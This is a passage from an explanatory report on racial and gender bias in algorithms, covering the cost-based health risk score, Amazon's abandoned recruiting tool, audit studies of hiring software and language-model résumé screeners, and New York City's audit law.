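The hospital's records allow a test of this because they show who joined the programme. Enrolled patients accounted for only 1.3 percent of patient-years, less than the 3 percent above the automatic cut-off. Even a very high score did not guarantee a place. Enrolment also depended on doctors' choices and on administrative rules, such as those about where patients received primary care and whether they lived in a nursing home.

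The researchers compared the actual enrolment with several simulated alternatives of the same size.

| How patients entered the programme | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Sickest predicted patients among those with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 4.7% |
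| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The random choice keeps the actual enrolment rate at each level of the score but removes human judgement about individual patients. Judgement and administrative rules together raised the Black share from 18.3 to 19.2 percent. Obermeyer and colleagues credit doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, but even this claim is too strong, because chance could easily have produced the difference they report (P = 0.83).

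Actual enrolment was also no better than random choice at finding patients with many chronic conditions. Doctors may have had good reasons for their choices that the data don't contain, such as a patient's willingness to take part. But they chose from a list the software had drawn up, and at this hospital they did not make up for the software's bias.

Human decisions may be more biased than an algorithm's. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that audits should always compare the two. In unpublished comparisons from public health, criminal justice and education, Ghani's team had found that the algorithms were biased but less so than the people. The hospital study doesn't make this comparison because it has no record of whom doctors would have chosen without the scores.

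### The maker's own test

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted Optum, which repeated it on its national data on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same bias. Among patients with equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. This total depends on how many Black patients the data included, so it can't be compared with the gap of one condition per patient at the hospital's cut-off.

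The researchers and the company then changed the target from future cost to an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell 84 percent, from 48,772 conditions to 7,758.

Some of that improvement was to be expected, since the new target included health and the test measured health. It still shows that the existing inputs contained enough information for the company to rank sick Black patients much higher without adding race or inventing a new method. Keeping cost in the index was also useful, because care-management programmes exist partly to save money, and a hospital may reasonably want to consider both health and cost.

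The national test removes much of the concern that the main study covered only one hospital. An academic medical centre may treat people and record their illnesses in unusual ways, but those local differences would not produce the same bias in millions of records from elsewhere. The national data can't show how other hospitals used the scores, but Obermeyer said in the later interview that his team's follow-up work had found many other health systems using them in a similar way.

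### The limits of recorded illness

A chronic condition enters the records only after someone diagnoses it. Suppose two patients each have five conditions, but one rarely sees a doctor and has only three on record. A model trained on recorded conditions will give that patient a lower score, just as a model trained on cost would.

Doctors at the hospital may have missed more conditions in Black patients than in white patients, because Black patients had fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year against 4.94) although they were sicker. If so, the real gap in illness at equal scores was larger than the one the researchers measured. Missed diagnoses therefore wouldn't justify using the cost score, but retraining on recorded conditions may leave some of the bias in place.

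Laboratory results offer a partial check, since a blood sugar reading doesn't depend on whether a doctor recorded a diabetes diagnosis. They showed the same gap, but they exist only for patients who were tested, and patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer tests. Modenesi and colleagues note more generally that an audit against a recorded outcome can't detect bias in that outcome. The fault in the cost score was detectable only because the data contained a better measure of illness.

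Obermeyer gave another example of a record that means different things for different groups. Doctors use a family history of breast cancer to decide whom to screen. The absence of a family history is less reassuring for a Black woman whose relatives had poor access to care, and may have had undiagnosed cancers, than for a white woman whose relatives had good care. A screening model that doesn't know the patient's race will treat the two histories alike.

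Even a perfect measure of illness would not show how much a patient would benefit from extra care. A patient with three conditions and badly controlled diabetes may gain much more from a nurse's phone calls than one with eight advanced conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals assume patients with greater needs benefit more. Testing this assumption would require a trial that offered places at random and compared improvement across levels of illness.

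The researchers had some evidence that the programmes work mainly by preventing the sudden crises that put people in hospital, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home without reducing spending overall. Avoidable cost may therefore be closer to benefit than either total cost or a count of conditions. A model trained on avoidable cost selected a group that was 21.0 percent Black, compared with 26.7 percent for chronic conditions and 14.1 percent for total cost. The size of the disadvantage to Black patients from using total cost depends on which alternative target a hospital prefers, but both alternatives in the study show one.

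### Cost-based scores after 2019

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, within a day or so of the study's publication. They demanded that the company show that the product, Impact Pro, was "not racially discriminatory" or stop using it, according to Government Technology. They also called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. But a failed calibration test does not by itself prove that a company broke health-care discrimination rules.

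UnitedHealth replied that it welcomed the researchers' "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost". The model did predict cost well, but the problem the study describes is the use of predicted cost as a measure of need. Cynthia Burghard, an analyst at the research firm IDC, asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it. She said good practice was to choose patients using several kinds of information besides cost. At this hospital, both were at fault, because the score understated Black patients' illness and the hospital used it to exclude people without further review. Burghard also described the software as a rules-based system rather than artificial intelligence, but the calibration test works the same way for either because it needs only scores and outcomes.

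In December 2019, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to two federal agencies and five of the country's largest health care companies about bias in health care algorithms (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*). They asked whether the companies routinely audited these algorithms for bias (Fierce Healthcare, *Senators seek answers from CMS, private payers on potential racial bias*). They also asked the agency that runs Medicare whether hospitals and insurers had to submit data on the algorithms they used.

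The letters record what officials wanted to know, but they don't show whether the product changed. The 84 percent reduction came from an experiment, and the 2019 study describes adding such a change to the product as a goal for a later version. The software remained in wide use. Obermeyer said in 2023 that the company estimated its software screened 70 million people a year, and that similar programs brought the total to 150 million.

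Some health systems sought help with their own software. In November 2019 the University of Chicago's business school set up a centre that advises them, and UChicago News' *New UChicago initiative aims to improve health care algorithms for underrepresented groups* reported that the centre often found the same fault, in which an algorithm accurately predicted the wrong quantity. The centre's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) tells organisations to start an audit by writing down what information an ideal algorithm would provide. The hospital would have written "who will benefit from extra care", which is different from "who will cost the most".

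A score that predicts cost doesn't always produce a racial gap in illness among patients with similar scores. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, examined software that their own firm sells. It predicts cost from a year of diagnoses and other claims data, but not from past costs. They scored 135,247 Black Medicare beneficiaries and an equal number of white beneficiaries of similar ages, then counted their chronic conditions in the following year. Among the top 3 percent of scores, white beneficiaries averaged 21.7 conditions and Black beneficiaries 21.5.

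Rode and Leida suggest that leaving out past costs helped to prevent bias. They did not compare the software with a version that included past costs, and a simpler explanation fits their figures. In the matched sample, Black beneficiaries had almost the same number of recorded conditions as white beneficiaries, 9.4 against 9.3, but their care cost 7 percent more. The bias at the hospital arose because less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. That gap was missing from these data, so there was no reason to expect a cost prediction to understate Black beneficiaries' illness.

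The firm had an interest in a favourable result, and its data had no laboratory results showing how severe the conditions were. Rode and Leida also acknowledge that they could not count undiagnosed conditions. Their test is still useful to an assessor, because it shows that the bias depends on the relation between cost and illness in the population where a hospital or insurer uses the score. A developer can measure that relation before training a model by comparing the costs of equally ill people in each group.

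The choice to predict cost rather than need can matter more when the cost predictions are more accurate. Medicare adjusts its payments to private insurers based on their members' expected costs. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* compares the current formula with a new model called Franklin, which predicts cost much better for every racial group studied. The current formula puts 10.1 percent of Black beneficiaries in the tenth of people with the lowest predicted costs. Franklin puts 15.8 percent there, close to the 16.0 percent whose actual costs were that low. For Hispanic beneficiaries, the share rises from 12.2 to 22.9 percent.

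This is clearly a better forecast of spending. But some people cost little because they are healthy and others because they don't get the care they need, and a model trained on cost can't separate the two groups. If Medicare based its payments on the new predictions, insurers would receive less money for many Black and Hispanic members, including those whose low costs came from untreated illness.

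## Reading a model trained on past hires: Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

Researchers could trace the hospital's problem to its target because they had the data. Nobody outside Amazon has had comparable data on its recruiting tool, and almost everything publicly known about the tool comes from Dastin's October 2018 report for Reuters. The details in that report fit the way simple text models work, and the arithmetic of such a model shows how a word can lower candidates' scores without anyone deciding that it should.

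### What Dastin reported

Dastin's five unnamed sources described a team in Edinburgh that began work in 2014 and grew to about a dozen people. The team was building programs to crawl the web and find people worth recruiting. One source said everyone wanted an engine that would take 100 résumés and return the best five.

The team created 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each one to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. Skills common to most IT applicants, such as writing code in various languages, had little effect on the one-to-five-star score. The word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", lowered the score, as did a degree from either of two all-women's colleges, which the informants didn't name. One informant said the models favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

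By 2015 Amazon had realised that its tool was not scoring candidates for software developer and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It edited the programs to neutralise particular terms, but the informants said the models could still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. Executives lost hope for the project, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

The informants said that, besides being biased, the models recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random, because of faults in the underlying data. Retellings often leave this out. The Greenlining Institute's *Algorithmic Bias Explained* (2021), for instance, says that researchers scrapped the experiment because they could not fix the bias. But a tool that recommends unqualified people is worth abandoning even if its bias can be fixed, so the project's end is weak evidence that the bias was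 unfixable.

Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, a statement Fortune (2018) also carried. This seems to conflict with the informants' account that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations. Both could be true if recruiters used the tool to find people to approach but not to judge people who had applied. In that case, recruiters might not have called a woman with a low score, and she wouldn't have known that a program had rated her.

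Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) calls the tool a trial project. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool that discriminated* says that Amazon used it from 2014 to early 2017 to select qualified candidates, which is more than Dastin established.

### How a word gets a negative weight

Dastin doesn't say what type of model Amazon built, but one of the simplest ways to score text is to count words. Suppose a company has 10,000 old applications, of which 1,000 led to a job. A program counts how many résumés in each group, hired and not hired, contain each word.

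| Word | Résumés of past hires | Résumés of other applicants | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| women's | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 540 of 9,000 (6%) | −1.10 |
| executed | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 540 of 9,000 (6%) | +0.69 |
| Java | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 6,120 of 9,000 (68%) | +0.03 |

The weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two shares:

weight = ln(share of hires' résumés with the word ÷ share of other résumés with the word)

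The program scores a new résumé by adding up the weights of its words. A word that is equally common in both groups has a weight of zero, so a skill most applicants list, such as Java in this example, hardly affects the score. Dastin's informants observed the same pattern at Amazon.

Suppose the rest of a woman's résumé gives her odds of 1 to 4, or a 20 percent chance, of resembling a past hire. The word "women's" is a third as common among hires as among others, so having it on her résumé divides her odds by three, to 1 to 12, or about 8 percent. The programmers never chose that penalty, and they might not notice it among 50,000 weights.

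The weight doesn't measure how much women lose overall. If only one woman in five uses the word, the other four avoid this penalty, though other words may count against them. Without the tool's selection rates for men and women, nobody can calculate its impact ratio.

Word counts may also explain the near-random recommendations. Dividing the data among 500 specialised models leaves fewer résumés for each, while the number of terms stays very large. If none of 50,000 terms had any connection with hiring, about 2,500 would still pass the usual 5 percent significance test by chance. A model that relied on such terms would recommend people for meaningless reasons. It could still disadvantage women, because a consistent penalty on a few words lowers their average score however noisy the rest of the score is.

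### Whether a mostly male pool explains the bias

A model that compares hired applicants with rejected ones would not become biased against women just because most of the résumés came from men, though this is the usual explanation for the bias in Amazon's tool, which was trained on ten years of résumés.

Suppose that one in five women who applied to the invented company mentions a "women's" activity and no man does. The counts in the table then mean that women were 100 of the 1,000 hires and 2,700 of the other 9,000 applicants. The company hired 3.6 percent of the women and 12.5 percent of the men. If it had hired 10 percent of each, "women's" would have appeared on 5.6 percent of the résumés among both the hires and the other applicants. The word's weight would have been zero, even though 72 percent of the applicants were men.

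The negative weight therefore comes from the difference in hiring rates. Either biased recruiters or a real gap in qualifications could have caused that difference, and the program would calculate the same weight in both cases.

A mostly male pool can be enough to produce a negative weight for "women's" if the model has a different target. *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* (Goodman, 2018), a post for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes software that looks for résumés resembling those of Amazon's existing engineers. To build it, a team might compare engineers' résumés with profiles from the web. If "women's" appeared in 2 percent of the engineers' résumés and 6 percent of the web profiles, its weight would again be −1.10, even if the company had treated every female applicant fairly.

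It isn't clear which of these Amazon did. Privacy International says that the tool learned from past hiring decisions, while Dastin says only that the models observed patterns in résumés submitted to the company. The right repair depends on which it was. Correcting unfair decisions in the records would help a model that learned from those decisions, but it would do little for a model that picks out people who resemble a mostly male staff. That model needs a different target, such as later job performance.

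### Why deleting words leaves the signal in place

Neutralising a term, as Amazon did, amounts to setting its weight to zero. Suppose the name of a women's college appears on 0.2 percent of hires' résumés and 0.6 percent of the other résumés. Its weight is also −1.10, and neutralising "women's" doesn't change it. If the programmers neutralise the college's name too, the model can still give a positive weight to "executed".

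Retraining a model after removing a word can make matters worse. When a model fits all its weights together, several words may jointly help it separate two groups, so removing one can increase the weight on the others. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) observed this in models that predicted people's occupations from 397,340 online biographies. When they deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" before training, their neural network relied more on the word "women".

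The deletions narrowed the differences in how often the models correctly identified men's and women's occupations, with almost no loss of accuracy. But large gaps remained for some occupations. A model that used only which words a biography contained could still predict the person's gender correctly 65.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. De-Arteaga and colleagues considered it infeasible to delete every word that was slightly more common for one gender, because there were so many.

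Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, tried to go much further with 709,000 real résumés from eight American IT firms. They matched men and women with similar experience, education and skills, then tested how well a model could tell the men's résumés from the women's. The table shows the chance that the model correctly identifies the man's résumé when it compares a random man's with a random woman's, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

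| What the researchers deleted | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word counts | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words, such as "womens" and "waitress" | Word counts | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same as in the row above | Neural network | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 most predictive terms | Neural network | 0.72 |
| Also the 40,000 most predictive terms | Neural network | 0.54 |

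Deleting names and obviously gendered words removed less than a third of the signal above chance, and switching to a stronger model restored most of the lost signal. The terms most typical of women included "Wellesley", a women's college, and "volunteered", while those most typical of men included "scout", "forklift" and "founded".

The researchers also trained a model to predict which applicants the firms had called back. Deleting terms did not reduce its accuracy until the gender model's result had fallen to about 0.7. Further deletions made its predictions worse, and it was useless by the time gender was nearly unrecognisable. The true trade-off could be worse, because Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain the gender model after each of the later deletions, and a retrained one might have detected new signals. It could also be better, because "accuracy" here means agreement with past recruiters.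 If those recruiters favoured men, some of the lost accuracy was only the loss of their bias.

Even words with the same meaning can reveal gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from identical profiles under different names, then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A word-count model still identified the gender of the original name in 82.5 percent of ChatGPT's résumés. *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist that would probably not appear on a list of suspicious words, had a weight of −0.99, pointing to a woman. The neutralised form of *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau*, which mean the same thing, had a weight of +0.60, pointing to a man.

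A model can recognise women's résumés without marking them down, but it will learn to mark them down if doing so helps it predict the outcomes it was trained on, as it would if those outcomes came from unequal hiring.

### What the case supports about race

The arithmetic works the same way for race. If the first row of the invented table were "Black Student Union" instead of "women's", the weight would still be −1.10. For a model to learn a racial bias this way, the hires it learns from must differ in racial makeup from the people it compares them with, and the résumés must contain terms that are more common in one racial group. Goodman suggests several such terms, including ZIP codes, Latino professional associations and languages spoken.

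How strongly a résumé signals ethnicity depends on its contents. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took résumés without names and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different ethnic groups in Singapore. Language models identified the intended ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages. But in the German experiment, the word-count model did no better than guessing at distinguishing ChatGPT's résumés for Turkish names from those for German names.

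Neither result is conclusive for real applicants. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose recognisable additions. Leininger and colleagues used the same profiles for both groups, so any ethnic signal had to come from the language model's wording. An employer would have to test its own applicants' résumés.

Dastin doesn't report that Amazon looked for racial bias in its tool, so the lack of any published finding about race is not evidence that the tool treated racial groups equally.

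Coverage linked the case with race from the start. Dastin quoted Goodman, who worked in the ACLU's Racial Justice Program, and Goodman's post two days later moved from the bias against women to how similar software might exclude people by race. *Amazon's now-defunct AI hiring tool was anti-woman*, from the Women's Media Center, placed the news alongside evidence that AI reproduces "racism and sexism". The Greenlining Institute included the case in a report on how algorithms can amplify systemic racism. All three correctly describe the tool's bias as against women, but a reader who remembers only the context could easily recall it as a case of racial bias.

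### Amazon's later hiring software

One source told Dastin that Amazon kept a much reduced version of the tool for chores such as removing duplicate profiles. Another said that a new team in Edinburgh was trying automated screening again, this time focusing on diversity. In December 2022 the recruiting trade site ERE (2022) described a leaked memo about a system called Automated Applicant Evaluation, which Amazon had begun developing years earlier.

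Amazon says that for some roles it now uses machine learning to move candidates forward without waiting for a recruiter to read their résumés. Recruiters review everyone else. The software therefore can't reject anyone by itself, but it can still create a racial gap, even if recruiters pass both groups at the same rate. Suppose it advances 30 percent of white applicants and 15 percent of Black applicants, and recruiters then pass 20 percent of the rest in each group. In total, 44 percent of white applicants and 32 percent of Black applicants go through, an impact ratio of 0.73.

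Amazon says that the tool works fairly and that successful candidates tend to be more diverse when it is used. An assessor would want the selection rates for each group at both stages. The question now extends beyond Amazon's own applicants. In April 2026 the company presented Connect Talent, which CGTN (2026) describes as software that helps other companies find and screen workers and can interview them without human intervention.

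## Testing hiring software for racial bias from outside

The public knows about Amazon's recruiting tool only because people familiar with the project talked to a reporter. Most hiring software has no such informants, but an assessor can still test it by sending invented applications and comparing the results. The same method works on an employer as a whole, whether a program or a recruiter reads the résumés.

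### Running an audit study

An audit study needs two equally good applications, one under a typically white name and one under a typically Black name. A recruiter would notice two word-for-word copies, so researchers who write to real employers choose each applicant's school, past jobs and layout at random to keep the two groups' résumés equally good on average. When a language model reads each résumé in a separate session, nothing carries over from the previous one, so the two copies can be identical except for the name.

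The researchers then submit the applications, record which ones advance, and compare the selection rates:

gap = share of white-named applications that advance − share of Black-named applications that advance

With identical copies, most pairs get the same answer twice and don't affect the gap. It depends only on the *split pairs*, in which one copy advances and the other doesn't:

gap = (b − c) ÷ all pairs

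where b is the number of pairs in which only the white-named copy advances, and c is the number in which only the Black-named copy does.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, wrote four pairs of applicants for each, and told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone interview for each applicant. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-3.5-turbo judged 24,024 pairs. Only the white-named applicant advanced in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named applicant in 443, so the interview rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for white-named applicants.

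If the names made no difference, each split pair would be like a coin toss, and the 1,396 split pairs would divide about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far the actual division is from an even one:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here the result is 509² ÷ 1,396, or about 186. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so chance is not a credible explanation. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap is 1.82 to 2.43 points.

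A small audit could easily miss a gap of this size. With 500 pairs and the same proportion of split decisions, the margin of error would be about 2.1 points in either direction, as large as the gap, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that there is no gap.

The calculation also has to account for pairs that share a job advertisement. If a model gives unusual results for one advertisement, all four pairs for that advertisement may be affected, so they provide less evidence than four independent pairs. Gao and colleagues therefore recalculated the gap 2,000 times, each time drawing whole advertisements at random instead of single pairs. They also tested 14 models, and 14 independent tests at the usual 5 percent level have about an even chance of producing at least one false alarm. To allow for this, they divided 5 percent by 14, which gives a stricter threshold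 of 0.36 percent for each model.

### What a name signals besides race

A name can suggest a person's age, religion or social class as well as their race. In 2017 the sociologist Michael Gaddis reported that Americans are more likely to recognise a name as Black if it is common among the children of less-educated Black mothers. Researchers who pick only the most recognisable names therefore tend to pick names that also suggest a poorer background.

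Suppose an employer's response rate is 1 percentage point lower for applicants it believes to be Black and 1 point lower again for those it believes grew up poor. Names that signal both would produce a gap of 2 points, and attributing all of it to race would overstate the effect of race. Names typical of middle-class Black families would remove the class signal, but if only half of recruiters recognised those names as Black, the measured gap would be half a point, which would understate the effect.

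This ambiguity matters more for explaining a gap than for showing that it does harm. An applicant called Lakisha loses the interview whether the recruiter dislikes her race or the background they associate with her name.

Using many names reduces the risk that one peculiar name distorts the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which tests language models on résumés, uses 320 first names, 40 for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. The first names come from lists built from voter registration and mortgage records. Surnames come from census figures, and men and women in the same racial group share a surname, so the surname can't cause a difference between them. The paper uses racial labels as shorthand for what a name suggests, not as facts about anyone's race.

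Gao and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling the job advertisements but not the names, so the intervals don't account for how the gap might differ with another list of names.

The attempts to remove gender from résumés showed that a name is only one signal among many. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), which reviews this research before turning to medicine, cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone. A system could therefore pass a test that varies only names and still disadvantage real Black applicants whose résumés mention a historically Black college or a Black professional association. Testers can vary those details in the same way, although, like names, they signal more than race.

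### How large employers respond

Researchers used audit studies on employers long before they used them on software. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with Black names got callbacks about 6.5 percent of the time, compared with about 9.7 percent for those with white names, an impact ratio of about 0.67.

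Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters provide the best recent baseline in *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent about 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the country's largest companies. Each vacancy received up to eight applications, half of them with distinctively Black names. They then counted how many applications led to a phone call, email or text message within 30 days. Black names reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points.

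About a quarter of the applications got a response, so the impact ratio was roughly 0.92, well above the four-fifths threshold. But this average hides large differences between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5 percent.

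Gao and colleagues give the gap in that study as 1.6 points after adjustment for employer and occupation, and conclude that GPT-3.5-turbo, with a gap of 2.12 points, was more biased than the employers. The original abstract gives the employers' gap as 2.1 points, which is about the same as the model's.

The comparison is loose in any case, because large companies already used screening software when Kline and colleagues sent their applications, so the "human" baseline may include some decisions by programs. An audit of an employer measures the combined result of every step between the application and the reply. It can show that Black applicants are worse off without showing whether a recruiter or a program is responsible.

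### Language models as résumé screeners

In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan ran the best-known test of language models on résumés and found a strong advantage for white-associated names. They tested three *embedding models*, which turn texts into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. A screening program can use these numbers to rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. They combined more than 500 real résumés and more than 500 job descriptions from nine occupations with 120 names. White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85.1 percent of the tests.

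That figure is the share of statistical tests with a significant result in one direction, though people often misread it as the share of jobs that would go to white applicants. With enough résumés, even a small advantage is significant, so a model that selected 10.5 percent of white-named résumés and 9.5 percent of Black-named ones in every test could score 100 percent.

Johann Gaebler and colleagues found a bias in the opposite direction in the same year. They took real applications for teaching jobs in a large American school district, altered them to imply different races and sexes, and asked chat models to rate the candidates. The models slightly favoured women and applicants who were not white.

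In 2025 Jiafu An and colleagues reported the scores that five chat models gave to about 361,000 invented résumés. Women of both races scored higher than comparable white men, while Black men scored lower. The researchers estimated that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points. A test that compared only the average scores of Black and white applicants could have missed the disadvantage for Black men. For example, if Black men scored 2 points below the white average and an equal number of Black women scored 2 points above it, the average racial gap would be zero.

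Newer models have mostly not favoured white names in simple tests. The table shows some of Gao and colleagues' results. A positive figure means white-named applicants advanced more often.

| Model | Released | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
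| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, seven clearly favoured Black-named applicants, including Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.70 points and GLM-5.1 by 1.60. Two more favoured them by about 0.4 points, but these gaps did not meet the stricter standard for multiple tests. The other four showed no significant gap.

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training, in which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text, first reversed the bias and then moved the models towards neutrality. The figures fit this explanation, but they include only one model from 2023, and the experiment did not vary the training. Several of the newer models are also the smaller, cheaper versions of their model families, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 models. An employer using a larger model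 with reasoning turned on could get a different result.

The racial gap also understates how often changing the name changed the decision. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent, though its gap was only 3 points. These figures imply that about 2,180 pairs favored the Black-named applicant and 1,460 favored the white-named applicant, so most of the differences cancelled out in the average. An employer should worry about this inconsistency even if the racial gap were zero, because a qualified person could lose an interview because of their name.

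#### Why the results disagree

The model's age is only part of the explanation. An embedding model, which measures how similar two texts are, may treat names differently from a chat model that has learned to avoid discriminatory answers. A preference for white names in one type of model doesn't contradict a preference for Black names in the other.

The racial gap in pass rates also depends on how many people the employer wants to select. Suppose a model adds 1 point to the score of every Black-named résumé. If the pass mark is 40 and nobody scores below 50, everyone passes and there is no gap. If the pass mark is 80 and a tenth of applicants would otherwise have scored between 79 and 80, the extra point creates a gap of 10 percentage points.

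Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks showed in 2025 that realistic details in a prompt can bring out bias that simple prompts do not. They added company names, descriptions of company culture taken from careers pages, and instructions to be highly selective. Models that had shown little or no bias then favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. An employer that tests its model with a short, neutral prompt may therefore miss bias that appears with the prompt it uses in hiring.

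Asking a model for ratings can also produce different results from asking it for rankings. A model that gives both copies of a résumé 8 out of 10 shows no gap. If it must rank one above the other, even a very slight preference will show up, and so will a tendency to favor whichever résumé comes first. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Vohra and Ravikiran found that the choice between rating and ranking affected results about as much as the applicants' demographics did. None of their 36 preregistered comparisons, which covered hiring, lending and medical triage, remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

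That is strong evidence against a large and universal bias in the models they tested, but weaker evidence against a gap of about 1 point or less. Gao and colleagues found gaps that small in most of their models, and detecting them takes thousands of pairs.

The same review lists older tests that found still other patterns. In one, based on more than 750,000 prompts about hiring and pay, models favoured names typical of white women. In another, models writing hiring emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants, but the pattern depended on the wording of the prompt. These results cannot be averaged into a single bias for "AI", so an employer, like a lender, has to test its own model with its own prompt, and also with its own pass mark.

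### What recruiters do with a biased recommendation

Vendors often respond to concerns about bias by saying that a person makes the final decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues tested how much this protects against bias. They asked 528 people to choose applicants for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. The résumés were equally good and signalled race through names and affinity group memberships.

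Participants chose applicants of each race at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90 percent of the time. This happened whichever group was favoured, which suggests that participants were deferring to the system rather than acting on their own preferences.

The participants had no stake in the outcome, and real recruiters may know the job well enough to disagree with the software. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that human review alone will correct a biased ranking. An assessor can check this at a particular employer by comparing how often recruiters overrule the software for each group.

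### New York City's compulsory audits

Outside tests of hiring software use invented applicants, but New York City requires employers to publish figures about real ones. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit results and tell candidates about the tool.

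If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If it gives scores, the auditor uses a *scoring rate* in place of the selection rate:

scoring rate = members of a group who score above the median ÷ all members of that group

The median is the middle score among all applicants, and the employer's real cut-off may be much higher. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants take a test, and 50 in each group score above the median. The scoring rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are white, Black applicants have an impact ratio of 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33, which the published audit would not show.

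Combining results from different jobs can also hide a gap. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites Stanford research that found a tool can pass an audit in aggregate and still systematically screen out Black applicants. For example, suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for each of two jobs.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
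|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Cleaner | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 2.00 |
| Both jobs | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.00 |

The combined figures are perfectly equal, although the tool steers Black applicants away from the engineering job.

Even a well-designed calculation of this kind measures only the raw disparity. These audits compare everyone who applied, rather than equally good applications as an audit study does, so a low ratio may reflect a difference in qualifications. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although publishing it might lead to a lawsuit.

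For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other 373 may not have been breaking the law, because the law applies only to tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in it. Each employer decides whether its tool meets that definition, and outsiders can't see how it decided. An employer with an unflattering result has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't cover its tool, so the published ratios are probably not typical.

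The penalty is up to $1,500 per violation, counted by the day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). The city's consumer agency acts mainly on complaints. An audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 found that the agency had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

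Job applicants rejected by hiring software are in a poor position to complain of racial bias, because they usually don't know that software was involved and can't tell from one rejection how it treats a group.

### Mobley v. Workday

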